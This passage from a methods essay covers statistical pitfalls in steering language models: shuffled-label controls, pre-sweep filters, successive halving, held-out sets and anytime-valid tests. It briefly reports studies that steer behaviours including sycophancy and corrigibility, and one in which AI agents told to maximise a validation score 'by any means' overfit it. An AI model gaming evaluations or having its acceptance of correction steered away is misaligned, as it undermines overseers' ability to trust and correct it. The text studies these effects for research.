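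Steering a similar feature in the Qwen model replaced disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 answers at that steering strength avoided repeating phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other clear case. They attribute this to the model repeating itself at the strengths that would reveal a change of voice.

### Shuffled labels can rebuild the real direction

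Many steering vectors come from labelled pairs of texts. In a standard method, researchers subtract the activations for the unwanted answer from those for the wanted one in each pair, then average the differences to get the vector. Luo and colleagues tested a vector of this type that was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. To find out whether the labels matter, researchers can swap the labels in about half the pairs, chosen at random, and recompute the average. Only the labels change, while the texts, model and method stay the same.

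Luo and colleagues compared the real vector with 320 vectors of this kind, 320 random directions, and 320 random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. They scored how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other on 128 questions. The real vector raised this score by 4.23.

| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors that beat the real one | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
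|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random, within eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

They had set the significance threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the real vector passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the one with shuffled labels. The number of comparison vectors limits how small a p-value can be. The formula, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends, is

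p = (1 + number of comparison vectors that do at least as well)/(1 + number of comparison vectors)

With 100 vectors per family, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/101. Holm's correction for three families raises that to about 0.03, so no vector could have passed. With 320 vectors per family, the smallest corrected p-value is 3/321, or just over 0.009.

The cosines in the last column of the table explain the near miss. A cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. A truly random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the real one, and the random directions here typically had a cosine of about 0.014 with it. The shuffled-label vectors typically had a cosine of about 0.58. The four that beat the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they pointed in much the same direction as it did.

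Suppose, as an extreme case, that every pair gives the same difference vector, d. Reversing some of the pairs makes some copies of d cancel, so the average is a shorter vector pointing along d or opposite to it. Once its strength is adjusted to match the real vector, about half of the shuffled vectors would be exact copies of the real one and the other half exact opposites, so no direction could pass the test, however meaningful its labels.

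In general, let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, n the number of pairs, and u the real direction with length one. A shuffled average has a typical component along u of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n and a typical total length of rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The typical cosine is the ratio of the two:

A = rms(dᵢ·u)/rms(‖dᵢ‖)

The √n cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. The result depends on how much of each pair's difference points along the average. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the typical cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, although all the models belonged to the Qwen family.

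Luo and colleagues note that this overlap does not make the test invalid. If the labels were arbitrary, the real vector would be one more shuffle, and the p-value would be correct. But failing the test is weak evidence against a vector when many of the vectors it is compared with are near copies of it. They recommend reporting A and the cosines beside the p-value, which requires no further model runs. A vector can still pass the test. With a slightly different shuffling method, a vector that makes the model continue English text in French beat all three kinds of comparison vector in both models they tried.

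Beating random directions shows only that a vector points roughly the right way, and many other directions would pass the same test. On average, the 320 random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect. This average reflects the effect of disturbing the model at all, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so effects that reverse with the sign cancel. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect. Two of the three SAE features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered together overlap nearly that much, with a cosine of 0.24. These percentages come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the relation between cosine and effect may differ elsewhere.

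An SAE learns its features without labels, so shuffling applies to a feature screen only when labels helped to choose the candidates. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked features by how much more active they were on introspective answers than on answers about recipes and car repairs. They shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference in activity across all the features each time. The real maximum was 31.6, compared with an average of 1.4 in the shuffles, and no shuffle reached it. This test uses the maximum in the same way as the Westfall–Young procedure, but it tests association rather than steering, and it would be surprising if no feature's activity differed between such different topics. To test steering, researchers would also rank the features again with the shuffled labels, put the top ones through the full sweep over strengths, and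 check whether the features chosen with the real labels do better.

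## Cutting the candidate list before the full sweep

The full imaginary screen needs a million steered answers, most of them for features that do nothing useful. Researchers can avoid generating many of these answers with a *filter*, a test that uses less compute and removes candidates before the full sweep. A shorter list also means fewer comparisons. With 40 useless features instead of 500, the best score at one fixed strength averages +4.8 instead of +6.8, and the Bonferroni limit falls from +8.3 to +6.8.

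These figures hold only if the filter doesn't favour features that will score well by luck. A filter can also throw away features that work, and researchers have rarely measured how often that happens.

### The independence condition

*Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments* (Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber, 2010) shows that for later corrections to remain valid after filtering, the filter score of a feature with no effect must carry no information about its later test score. The p-value of such a useless feature is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the filter is unrelated to that p-value, the p-values of the useless features that survive are still spread evenly, and researchers need to correct only for the tests they go on to run. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) describes the opposite case, in which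 the filter removes useless features unevenly across the range of p-values and the correction is biased.

The filter score should be related to the test score among features that work, or the filter will discard good and bad features alike. Bourgon and colleagues tested 12,625 genes for differences in activity between two groups of leukaemia patients, with 79 patients in total. When they first discarded the genes that varied least across all the patients, they found up to 50% more differences at the same false discovery rate. Discarding half the genes at random roughly halved the number they found. Discarding genes with low average activity also reduced the number once they removed more than a quarter of the list.

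A filter can violate the condition without using the group labels. Suppose an algorithm sorts the patients into two clusters by gene activity, and researchers keep the genes that differ most between the clusters. If some genes differ strongly between the real groups, the clusters will match those groups, and the filter will select genes by the same difference the test measures.

### Three filters for a feature screen

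Researchers can filter features by how often they are active on the question prompts, without looking at any answers. This filter meets the condition because when steering with a useless feature flips an answer, it is as likely to fix the answer as to break it, however often the feature is normally active. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* makes a similar argument for filtering genes by their average count across all samples, the method used by DESeq2, a widely used genetics program.

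Another filter ranks features by whether they are active when the unsteered model answers correctly, as CorrSteer does. If the ranking uses the test questions, it is not independent of the test score, because the unsteered answers enter both. Suppose a useless feature is active on 40 of the 200 questions, and steering makes the model answer those 40 afresh, with an even chance of being right each time. On average, steering fixes ten answers and breaks ten. But if the unsteered model, by chance, got only 14 of the 40 right, steering will fix 13 and break 7 on average, an apparent gain of 3 percentage points. A filter that keeps features associated with wrong answers would favour this feature. One that keeps features associated with right answers makes useless features look harmful. Computing the correlation on separate questions avoids both biases.

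Correlation with an answer may also be a poor guide to which features change that answer when steered. Guo and colleagues steered along the directions most strongly associated with an answer. The association coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects, and had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases.

If researchers cut the list using a trial steering run on the same questions as the full sweep, the filter score is also one of the test scores. Suppose they steer 500 useless features at one of the sweep's ten strengths and keep the best 40. Those 40 average +4.2 points at that strength. If scores at different strengths have a correlation of 0.8, the same 40 also average +3.3 points at the other nine, so the selection has biased the full sweep before it begins.

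A filter that breaks the condition can still save compute, provided researchers correct for all 5,000 combinations of feature and strength rather than just the 400 they tested in full. If the filter meets the condition, they need to correct only for the tests they ran in full, as *Identifying significant gene‐environment interactions* notes for two-stage searches in genetics.

### Filters based on a feature's output

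A filter based only on when a feature is active can miss what the feature does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, examined 215 features for which they had good descriptions of both. For 71% of them, the words that activated the feature and the words it promoted had different meanings. One feature was active on "progress" but promoted British forms such as "whilst".

Arad and colleagues therefore filter by an *output score*, the quick test of a feature's effect mentioned earlier. They first project the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then amplify the feature strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked of those 20 tokens among its predictions for the next one. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

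output score = (1 − r/V)·p with steering − (1 − r/V)·p without steering

For any likely token, r is much smaller than V, so the score is close to the increase in probability. Computing it took about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or 50 minutes for 500 features. The score uses no exam questions, so it meets the independence condition.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use a similar neutral opening but ignore which tokens the feature promotes. They measure the change in *token confidence*, which in their settings is the log-probability of the model's most likely next token, and keep features with a large change in either direction.

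Both groups tested their filters with AxBench, which scores steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the target concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table gives average scores.

| Study | Model | No filter | Output score | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.293 | 0.546 | not tested |
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.387 | 0.470 | not tested |
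| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores for SAE features. Their filter improved scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. These figures also use the best of four thresholds.

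Selection probably inflates the token-confidence results more. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several sets of features, some with only one to five members, scored each set and kept the best. Averages over so few features are noisy, so the highest will tend to be too high. In the table, token confidence beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%, while the abstract gives an average improvement of 52.52%. That figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs.

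Liu and colleagues found no benefit from the output score on Gemma-2-2B. They compared filters by the average steering score at every possible length of shortlist. Their own filter, in which a language model judges descriptions of each feature's inputs and outputs, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, so the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. Their judge, instructions and rule for choosing strengths differed from those of Arad and colleagues, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it makes the output score hard to trust on a new model. Liu and colleagues' filter used about 758,000 tokens to describe one feature, as many as 200 steered answers of 3,800 tokens each.

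The averages from Arad and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many good features a filter discards, which none of these comparisons measures directly. They counted how often each feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per continuation, and discarding the 60% of features with output scores below 0.01 raised it by about 0.4. The discarded features must therefore have averaged 0.2 to 0.3, which is about 30% of all the appearances. The count also favours the filter, because it uses the same 20 tokens as the output score. In an accuracy screen, this filter would probably discard a feature that helped with arithmetic without making any particular word much more likely.

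Filters that favour features with strong effects on the output can also raise the noise. Suppose a filter keeps 40 features that flip 20% of answers instead of the usual 10%. The best useless feature among them would score +6.8 on average, the same as the best of 500 useless features that flip 10%, so the shorter list doesn't lower the top raw score expected by chance. The sign test remains valid because it accounts for the number of flips.

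### Forecasting side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which features would steer cleanly. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured each feature's stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently steering the feature changes the model's next-word scores in the same direction across texts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that steering disturbs, divided by the size of steering's effect on the next-word scores.

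A regression then predicted both from statistics that can be computed without steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles others in the dictionary, how often it is active alongside other features, and which words it promotes directly. These predictions ranked features better than activation frequency alone in all four models. Averaged over eight measures of steering behaviour, the rank correlation was higher by 0.39 in GPT-2 small, 0.42 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B.

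Duan then steered features the regression had not seen, using new texts and choosing the 25 to 32 features with the best forecasts and the 25 to 32 with the worst. Because Duan steered the rejected features too, we can tell from the p-values how often a randomly chosen "messy" feature was in fact cleaner than a randomly chosen "clean" one.

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Messy one more stable | Collateral, clean / messy | Messy one had less collateral |
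|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 16% | 3.49 / 4.01 | 33% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 7% | 0.68 / 0.71 | about half |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 63% | 0.43 / 0.45 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 41% | 0.21 / 0.28 | 18% |

Mistakes would be more common near a real cut-off, since these groups come from opposite ends of the ranking. The forecasts worked for both properties only in GPT-2 small, and the most informative statistic differed between models. Researchers would therefore have to steer a few hundred features in each new model to train the regression, so the filter would save much less work. A clean feature may also have no effect on accuracy, so this filter is better for choosing among features that already work.

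### The budget of a two-stage screen

A trial run is the most direct filter for accuracy because it measures accuracy. Steering all 500 features at one strength on 200 questions takes 100,000 answers. Testing the best 40 at all ten strengths takes another 80,000, for a total of 180,000 instead of the million needed for a full sweep of all 500.

The 80,000 answers should come from fresh questions. Reusing the original 200 would save only the 8,000 answers already generated for the 40 features at the trial strength. It would also keep almost all the selection bias, because a feature lucky enough to score highest in the full sweep nearly always does well in the trial on the same questions.

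The table compares the designs. The last column is each design's chance of confirming a feature that adds 4 points at the trial strength, when the feature is tested at that strength.

| Design | Steered answers | Best useless score | Bonferroni limit | Chance of confirming a 4-point feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep, 200 questions | 1,000,000 | +7.9 | +9.5 | under 1% |
| Two stages, same 200 questions | 172,000 | about +7.9 | +9.5 | under 1% |
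| Two stages, 200 fresh questions | 180,000 | +6.0 | +8.2 | 2% |
| Two stages, 2,250 fresh questions | 1,000,000 | +1.8 | +2.4 | 64% |

Reducing the number of comparisons helps little by itself. The large improvement in the last row comes from using the answers this frees up to test the 40 remaining candidates on more questions, if that many questions exist. Even then, the best score is too high on average, because researchers pick it from 400 combinations.

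Errors in the trial account for nearly all of the remaining 36%. When most features are useless, a feature needs a measured gain of about 3.1 points to reach the top 40. A feature that truly adds 4 points misses this cutoff 35% of the time, and one that adds 6 points misses it 10% of the time.

These figures do not include features that have an effect only at other strengths. Such a feature reaches the top 40 only by luck, about 8% of the time. Features whose directions have few close neighbours in the dictionary are especially likely to be missed, since Khan and colleagues found that they tend to need stronger steering. A trial at a higher strength would catch more of them, but it would also break more answers.

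Researchers can check for such losses by adding 20 randomly chosen rejects to the second stage, which requires another 40,000 answers at 200 questions per cell. This check is rough because, even if the second stage would detect every working feature and finds none among the 20, up to 14% of the rejects (64 of the 460) could still work, at 95% confidence.

### Successive halving

The two-stage design uses as much compute on obviously poor features as on borderline ones. *Successive halving* generalises it to many rounds. Researchers test every candidate on a few questions, drop the worse half, double the number of questions for the rest, and repeat. Each round takes about the same compute, because half as many features are each tested on twice as many questions.

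| Round | Features | Fresh questions | Steered answers | Chance that a 4-point feature survives the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 12,500 | 74% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 12,500 | 81% |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 12,500 | 90% |
| 4 | 62 | 200 | 12,400 | 96% |

The four rounds leave 31 features after about 50,000 answers. A 4-point feature has a 52% chance of being among them, which is the product of the values in the last column. If researchers instead used 50,000 answers in a single trial, with 100 questions for each of the 500 features, it would reach the top 31 only 39% of the time. Halving does better because it drops features that look poor and uses the remaining answers to measure the promising ones more precisely.

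Most losses of useful features happen in the first round, when each feature is tested on only 25 questions. Starting with more questions reduces that risk but requires more answers. Researchers can also treat each combination of feature and strength as a separate candidate, so that a feature that works only at high strength can survive. With 25 questions per candidate, the first round then requires 125,000 answers, ten times as many as before, but four such rounds would still take half as many answers as the full sweep.

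## Dev sets and held-out sets

A filter or trial run shortens the list of candidate features, but those that remain were selected partly for their scores. Measuring them without selection bias requires a held-out set.

### Three jobs for data

A steering experiment uses data for three jobs: building the steering vectors or ranking the candidate features, choosing a feature and strength, and measuring the final choice. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), a study of models that review scientific papers, uses separate data for each. The researchers built a steering vector from 5,000 papers by contrasting official reviews with the model's own. They used 100 other pairs of papers and reviews to choose the layers and strength. They first compared several ranges of layers at a fixed strength and picked the last layer alone, then compared eight strengths at that layer. The researchers used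 a third set of papers only for the evaluation.

The final measurement is unbiased if researchers freeze the feature, layer and strength before they use the held-out set. Let w be the frozen choice, θ(w) its true effect and z′(w) its score on the held-out questions. The dev set determined w, and the held-out questions are independent of the dev set, so knowing that w won says nothing about its errors on the new questions. Hence

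E[z′(w) given the dev set] = θ(w)

This is true however many candidates the researchers tried. If no feature in the imaginary screen works, the winner averages +7.9 on the dev set and zero on the held-out set.

The dev questions don't have to resemble the held-out ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes choosing steering strengths on 30 invented conflicts between instructions and testing them on two separate benchmarks. This mismatch can lead to a poor choice of strength, but it does not inflate the final score.

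A held-out score can be unbiased and still show that the selected feature was a bad choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of experiments on tuning the settings of machine-learning models. In about 60% of runs, the final setting was truly the best of those that had led at some point in the search. In about 10%, it was worse than the first setting tried. These figures exclude runs in which tuning could hardly have helped. The equivalent mistake in a feature screen is to choose a feature that does worse than no steering, which a negative held-out score would reveal.

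The bias returns if researchers test several frozen features on the held-out set and report only the best. With 1,000 held-out questions, the standard error is 1 point, so the best of ten useless features shows a gain of 1.5 points on average. Researchers can avoid this by reporting all ten results or by naming one feature as the main result before the test.

### How many held-out questions

Suppose researchers want to confirm features that truly add g to accuracy. The number of questions they need is approximately

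n = f · (z₁ + z₂)²/g²

where f is the flip rate, z₁ is the number of standard errors a score must reach to pass the test, and z₂ depends on how often a working feature should pass. For ten features, a one-sided Bonferroni test at 5% requires z₁ = 2.58, and an 80% chance of passing requires z₂ = 0.84. With a flip rate of 10% and a gain of 3 points, the formula gives 0.10 × 3.42²/0.03², or about 1,300 questions.

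| True gain (points) | Questions to confirm one feature | Questions to confirm each of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,550 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 690 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 390 | 730 |
| 5 | 250 | 470 |

The 80% applies to each feature separately, so if all ten truly add 3 points, about eight will pass. The number of questions needed is proportional to the flip rate, which researchers can estimate from the dev set.

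Because such a follow-up takes so little compute compared with the full screen, researchers are more likely to run short of questions.

The winning feature's dev score tends to overstate its true gain, so it is a poor basis for choosing the size of the held-out set. In the imaginary screen with τ = 1, the winner scores +7.4 on the dev set but truly adds 1.2 points. A held-out set sized to detect a 7.4-point gain would have about 210 questions and would confirm the feature about 2% of the time. Detecting a 1.2-point gain would take about 8,100 questions. Shrinking the dev score before choosing the size gives a more realistic estimate of the gain.

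### When there are too few questions to split

With only 300 questions, a single split leaves too few for both choosing and testing. *Nested cross-validation* lets every question serve both purposes, though never in the same round:

1. Divide the questions into five groups of 60.
2. Set one group aside and run the entire selection on the other 240 questions, including the choice of feature, layer and strength.
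3. Score the selected feature on the 60 questions set aside.
4. Repeat for each group and average the five scores.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed that the error estimate can be too low without the outer loop. They simulated datasets of 40 patients with 6,000 gene measurements each, all unrelated to the patients' diagnoses, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new patients. They tuned one type of classifier by ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, and kept the setting with the lowest error. That error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in almost a fifth of the datasets. Nested cross-validation, which adds the outer loop, gave 54.2%.

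Varma and Simon attribute the extra 4.2 points to training on 39 patients instead of 40, but a larger training set would not help when the data are meaningless. A more likely cause is that they left out one patient at a time from two groups of 20. This always made the left-out patient's group the smaller one, which could bias the classifier towards the wrong group.

Nested cross-validation requires little extra computation when researchers screen ready-made SAE features, because they don't have to train any models. The answer to a question under a given feature and strength doesn't depend on which group the question is in, so researchers can generate every answer once and calculate the results of each round from the same table. They would, however, have to rebuild a steering vector in every round if it was built from the same questions. The method has a reputation for being slow where each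 setting requires training. According to *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017), K groups and C settings require training K × ((K − 1) × C + 1) models, which is about 100,000 for five groups and 5,000 settings.

The result describes the search procedure rather than any one feature, because each round may select a different feature and usually will when there is no clear winner. Researchers can use it to estimate how much accuracy this kind of search tends to add, but they still have no independent test of the feature they finally choose using all 300 questions.

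The estimate is also noisy. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) reports that intervals from nested cross-validation contain the true error more often than ordinary ones, but vary a lot and are too wide in small samples.

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) argues that the outer loop is often unnecessary. Across 12 learning algorithms and 115 datasets, ordinary cross-validation led to choices about as good as those from nested cross-validation. This matches the earlier finding that uncorrected scores are good enough for ranking equally noisy features. But Wainer and Cawley accept that the ordinary estimate is biased, and they limit their conclusion to algorithms with few settings to tune. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites evidence that the bias grows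 with the number of settings and is worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, a common size for dev sets.

### Near-duplicates and shared templates

A random split doesn't make the held-out questions independent of the dev set if some of them are near-copies of dev questions. Suppose half the held-out questions have a near-duplicate in the dev set, and steering effects on the two versions have a correlation of 0.8. Then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the winning feature's chance gain on the dev set carries over to the held-out set. A useless feature that scored +7.9 on the dev set would score about +3.2 on the held-out set. With 1,300 questions, that is enough to pass the Bonferroni test for ten features.

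Shared templates cause the same problem. A random split of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts would put prompts that mention "the keys" in both the dev set and the held-out set, so the association between failure and the "cryptographic keys" feature would appear to replicate. The association would be real for prompts about keys, but it would be little evidence about other prompts.

Researchers can avoid this by assigning each group of related questions entirely to the dev set or the held-out set. In nested cross-validation, the inner and outer loops need the same grouping. The closest worked example is from physics. *Machine learning models for Si nanoparticle growth in nonthermal plasma* (2025) describes holding out all the data for one cluster of atoms at a time and splitting the inner loop the same way. In preliminary tests, this improved predictions for clusters the model had never seen.

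A held-out set also provides less information when its questions share templates. If 1,300 questions come from 130 templates with ten questions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 0.9 to 2.1 points, about the same as with 240 independent questions.

A gain can also depend on the subject of the questions. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either language-technology research or politics, and tested each vector on both subjects. In nine cases, steering had a clear effect on the subject the vector came from. The median effect on the other subject was 46.5% as large, although in three of the nine cases the effect was larger on the other subject.

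### A frozen test of steering vectors

That test was part of a larger study, *How Far Can You Steer?*, which is a good example of freezing. Raj steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Each question had two possible answers, and the behaviour score was the average probability the model gave to the one showing the behaviour. Each behaviour had its own three sets of questions, for building the vector, validation and the final test. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions in these sets, while corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, had only 204, 68 and 68.

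The procedure had four steps:

1. Build a vector at every layer by averaging the differences between activations for the two answers.
2. On the validation questions, steer at every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1. Then test the nine layers around the best one with nine coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and choose the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.
3. At that layer, choose the coefficient with the largest effect in each direction that keeps the loss of accuracy within a limit on three exams, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. If no coefficient qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
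4. Freeze the layer and coefficient, and test them on new behaviour questions and new exam questions. Never choose again after a failure.

Raj set limits on accuracy loss of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Each limit applied to the lower end of a confidence interval for the change in accuracy, so a setting passed only if the data made a larger loss unlikely. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction for each limit.

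| Limit on accuracy loss | Steered settings chosen | Behaviour effect confirmed | Accuracy within limit on new questions | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | not stated | not stated | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour hardly shrank between the validation and test questions, averaging 0.125 and 0.124 across the 109 distinct settings. The selection bias was small because there were few candidates and their effects were large compared with the noise. The two scores for a setting differed by 0.019 on average, which suggests a standard error of about 0.017 for each. In each direction, Raj chose among at most 36 combinations of layer and coefficient in the detailed search. Even if all 36 had been equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would have been only about 0.036 too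 high. The bias should be smaller than that, because neighbouring layers and coefficients have correlated errors and some settings are truly better than others. By contrast, the imaginary screen has 5,000 candidates, and its noise can be larger than the differences between them.

The exam results depended much more on noise. Suppose a setting does no harm and flips 2% of exam answers, half in each direction. With 1,500 questions, the standard error is 0.37 points, so a 95% interval extends 0.72 points below the measured change. The setting therefore meets the 1-point limit only if the measured change is −0.28 points or better. It would pass 78% of the time on each of the two exams with 1,500 new questions and 68% of the time on the one with 1,172. It would pass all three about 41% of the time, close to the 9 in 24 that did. At the 3-point limit, it would pass almost every time.

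The low pass rate at 1 point is therefore weak evidence of damage. Raj also notes that it may partly reflect conservative confidence bounds rather than a real loss of capability. Without the flip rates, we can't tell how much each contributed. A harmless setting with 2% flips would need about 2,300 questions per exam to have an 80% chance of passing all three. The failures at 3 points are more likely to reflect real losses. Selection also contributed at every limit, because settings whose losses happened to look small were more likely to pass a noisy limit.

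Raj then compared the steering vector in each of the 109 frozen settings with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind. The vector beat the 97.5th percentile of random directions of equal length in 96% of settings. It did so in 84% of settings when the random directions were matched for how much they disturbed unrelated text, and in 72.5% when the controls came from shuffled labels. The shuffled-label controls may have been the hardest to beat because they can contain much of the real direction. With 20 controls of each kind, no p-value can be below 1/21, and Raj treats these percentages as descriptive. The comparison is otherwise fair to the controls, because freezing the settings had already removed the advantage the real vector gained from the search.

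Later checks used the settings chosen at the 3-point limit. On 64 arithmetic problems not used for the limit, accuracy fell by 10 points on average, but the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. In free-form answers, steering changed sycophancy in the intended order, but steering hallucination in either direction increased it.

### How a held-out set wears out

Suppose ten features fail on the held-out set, and the researchers adjust the steering strengths and test again on the same questions. Those questions have influenced the choice of strengths, so they are now part of the dev set. If the researchers try 20 useless versions on the same 1,300 questions and report the best, its score will be up to 1.6 points too high on average.

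Combining many features that each did well by chance can inflate a held-out score even more. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could average better than 50% accuracy on new data. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

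A short calculation explains the 63% accuracy. The analyst kept only variables with a correlation of at least 0.01, one standard error, in the held-out set. By chance alone, such variables have an average correlation of about 0.01525. Adding 500 of them moves the total by 500 × 0.01525 = 7.6 in the right direction, compared with random variation of √500 = 22.4. This puts the classifier ahead by 0.34 standard deviations, which corresponds to 63% correct, even though no single variable looked impressive. A researcher who combines many features, keeping each one that slightly improves the held-out score, would make the same mistake.

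Dwork and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout* that limits what the analyst learns from each test. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training set with the result on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, which uses part of a fixed budget. The held-out set can then support very many tests, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation, with a threshold of 4 points, the algorithm prevented the false 63% result.

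It is a poor fit for a feature screen. The top features' dev scores are nearly all several points too high, so almost every test would use up some of the budget. A threshold of 4 points is also too coarse for gains of 3 points. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of held-out examples the guarantee requires, and the settings in the simulation were already looser than the proof allows. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) has a more modest aim, to confirm finished hypotheses before publication, which is closer to what a screen needs.

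Reusing a validation set often does less harm in practice than theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from one validation set. When the agents saw only their scores, results on the validation set stayed close to results on a hidden set. But when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation results were more than 10% better than hidden ones at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

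The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether the new model beat the best so far. This "ladder" limits how much information about the validation set reaches the agents. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of feedback up to the seventh improvement. Correcting for all of them guarantees that the final accuracy measured on 5,000 examples is within 4.7 points of the true value. With 1,300 questions, the margin would be about 9 points, too wide to confirm a 3-point gain.

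Bertran and colleagues attribute the good results to the simplicity of successful strategies, which another agent could usually reproduce from a 32-token description. The validation sets were also large, with at least 5,000 examples for most tasks. A search over thousands of features with 200 questions has neither advantage. Researchers who expect to test several rounds of features should therefore reserve fresh questions for each round, for example by splitting a pool of 5,200 into four sets of 1,300.

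### Looking at results early

Even if researchers test only one frozen feature, checking it repeatedly as new answers arrive raises the false positive rate. If they apply an ordinary two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they will declare a feature with no effect helpful or harmful about 19% of the time.

*Anytime-valid* methods allow such checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies them to experiments that change a model's internal activations. The method gives a confidence interval for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value, so researchers can stop whenever they like.

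The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible sample sizes, but it doesn't account for how little the scores vary. For an accuracy change after 1,300 questions, its interval would extend about 17 points on each side. A better version works like a bet and is easy to apply to steering. The capital starts at 1, grows by 30% whenever steering fixes an answer, and shrinks by 30% whenever steering breaks one. If the feature has no effect, fixes and breaks are equally likely, so the capital is an e-value like those in Khera's method. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, which is the Bonferroni limit for ten features.

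If the feature truly adds 3 points and flips 10% of answers, 65% of the flips are fixes. The capital then grows to 200 after about 1,200 questions on average, and within about 1,650 questions 80% of the time. A test with a fixed number of questions needs 1,300 for the same 80% chance, so being able to stop early requires having modestly more questions available. If the true gain were 1.5 points, bets of the same size would make no progress on average. Asiaee's method avoids this by adjusting each bet to the data so far.

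Asiaee used both versions to test whether 13 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, account for at least 90% of a behaviour in GPT-2 small. The betting version needed 102 examples, while the simpler one needed 1,875. In another experiment, Asiaee checked the intervals after every ten samples and stopped as soon as they excluded a chosen value. The intervals still contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed.

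These guarantees cover one feature chosen in advance. When researchers scan many candidates, Asiaee recommends either dividing the permitted error among all of them or stating that the intervals are too optimistic because of selection. Researchers using this method also can't switch to a new feature and reuse the old questions.

### Undisclosed choices and preregistration

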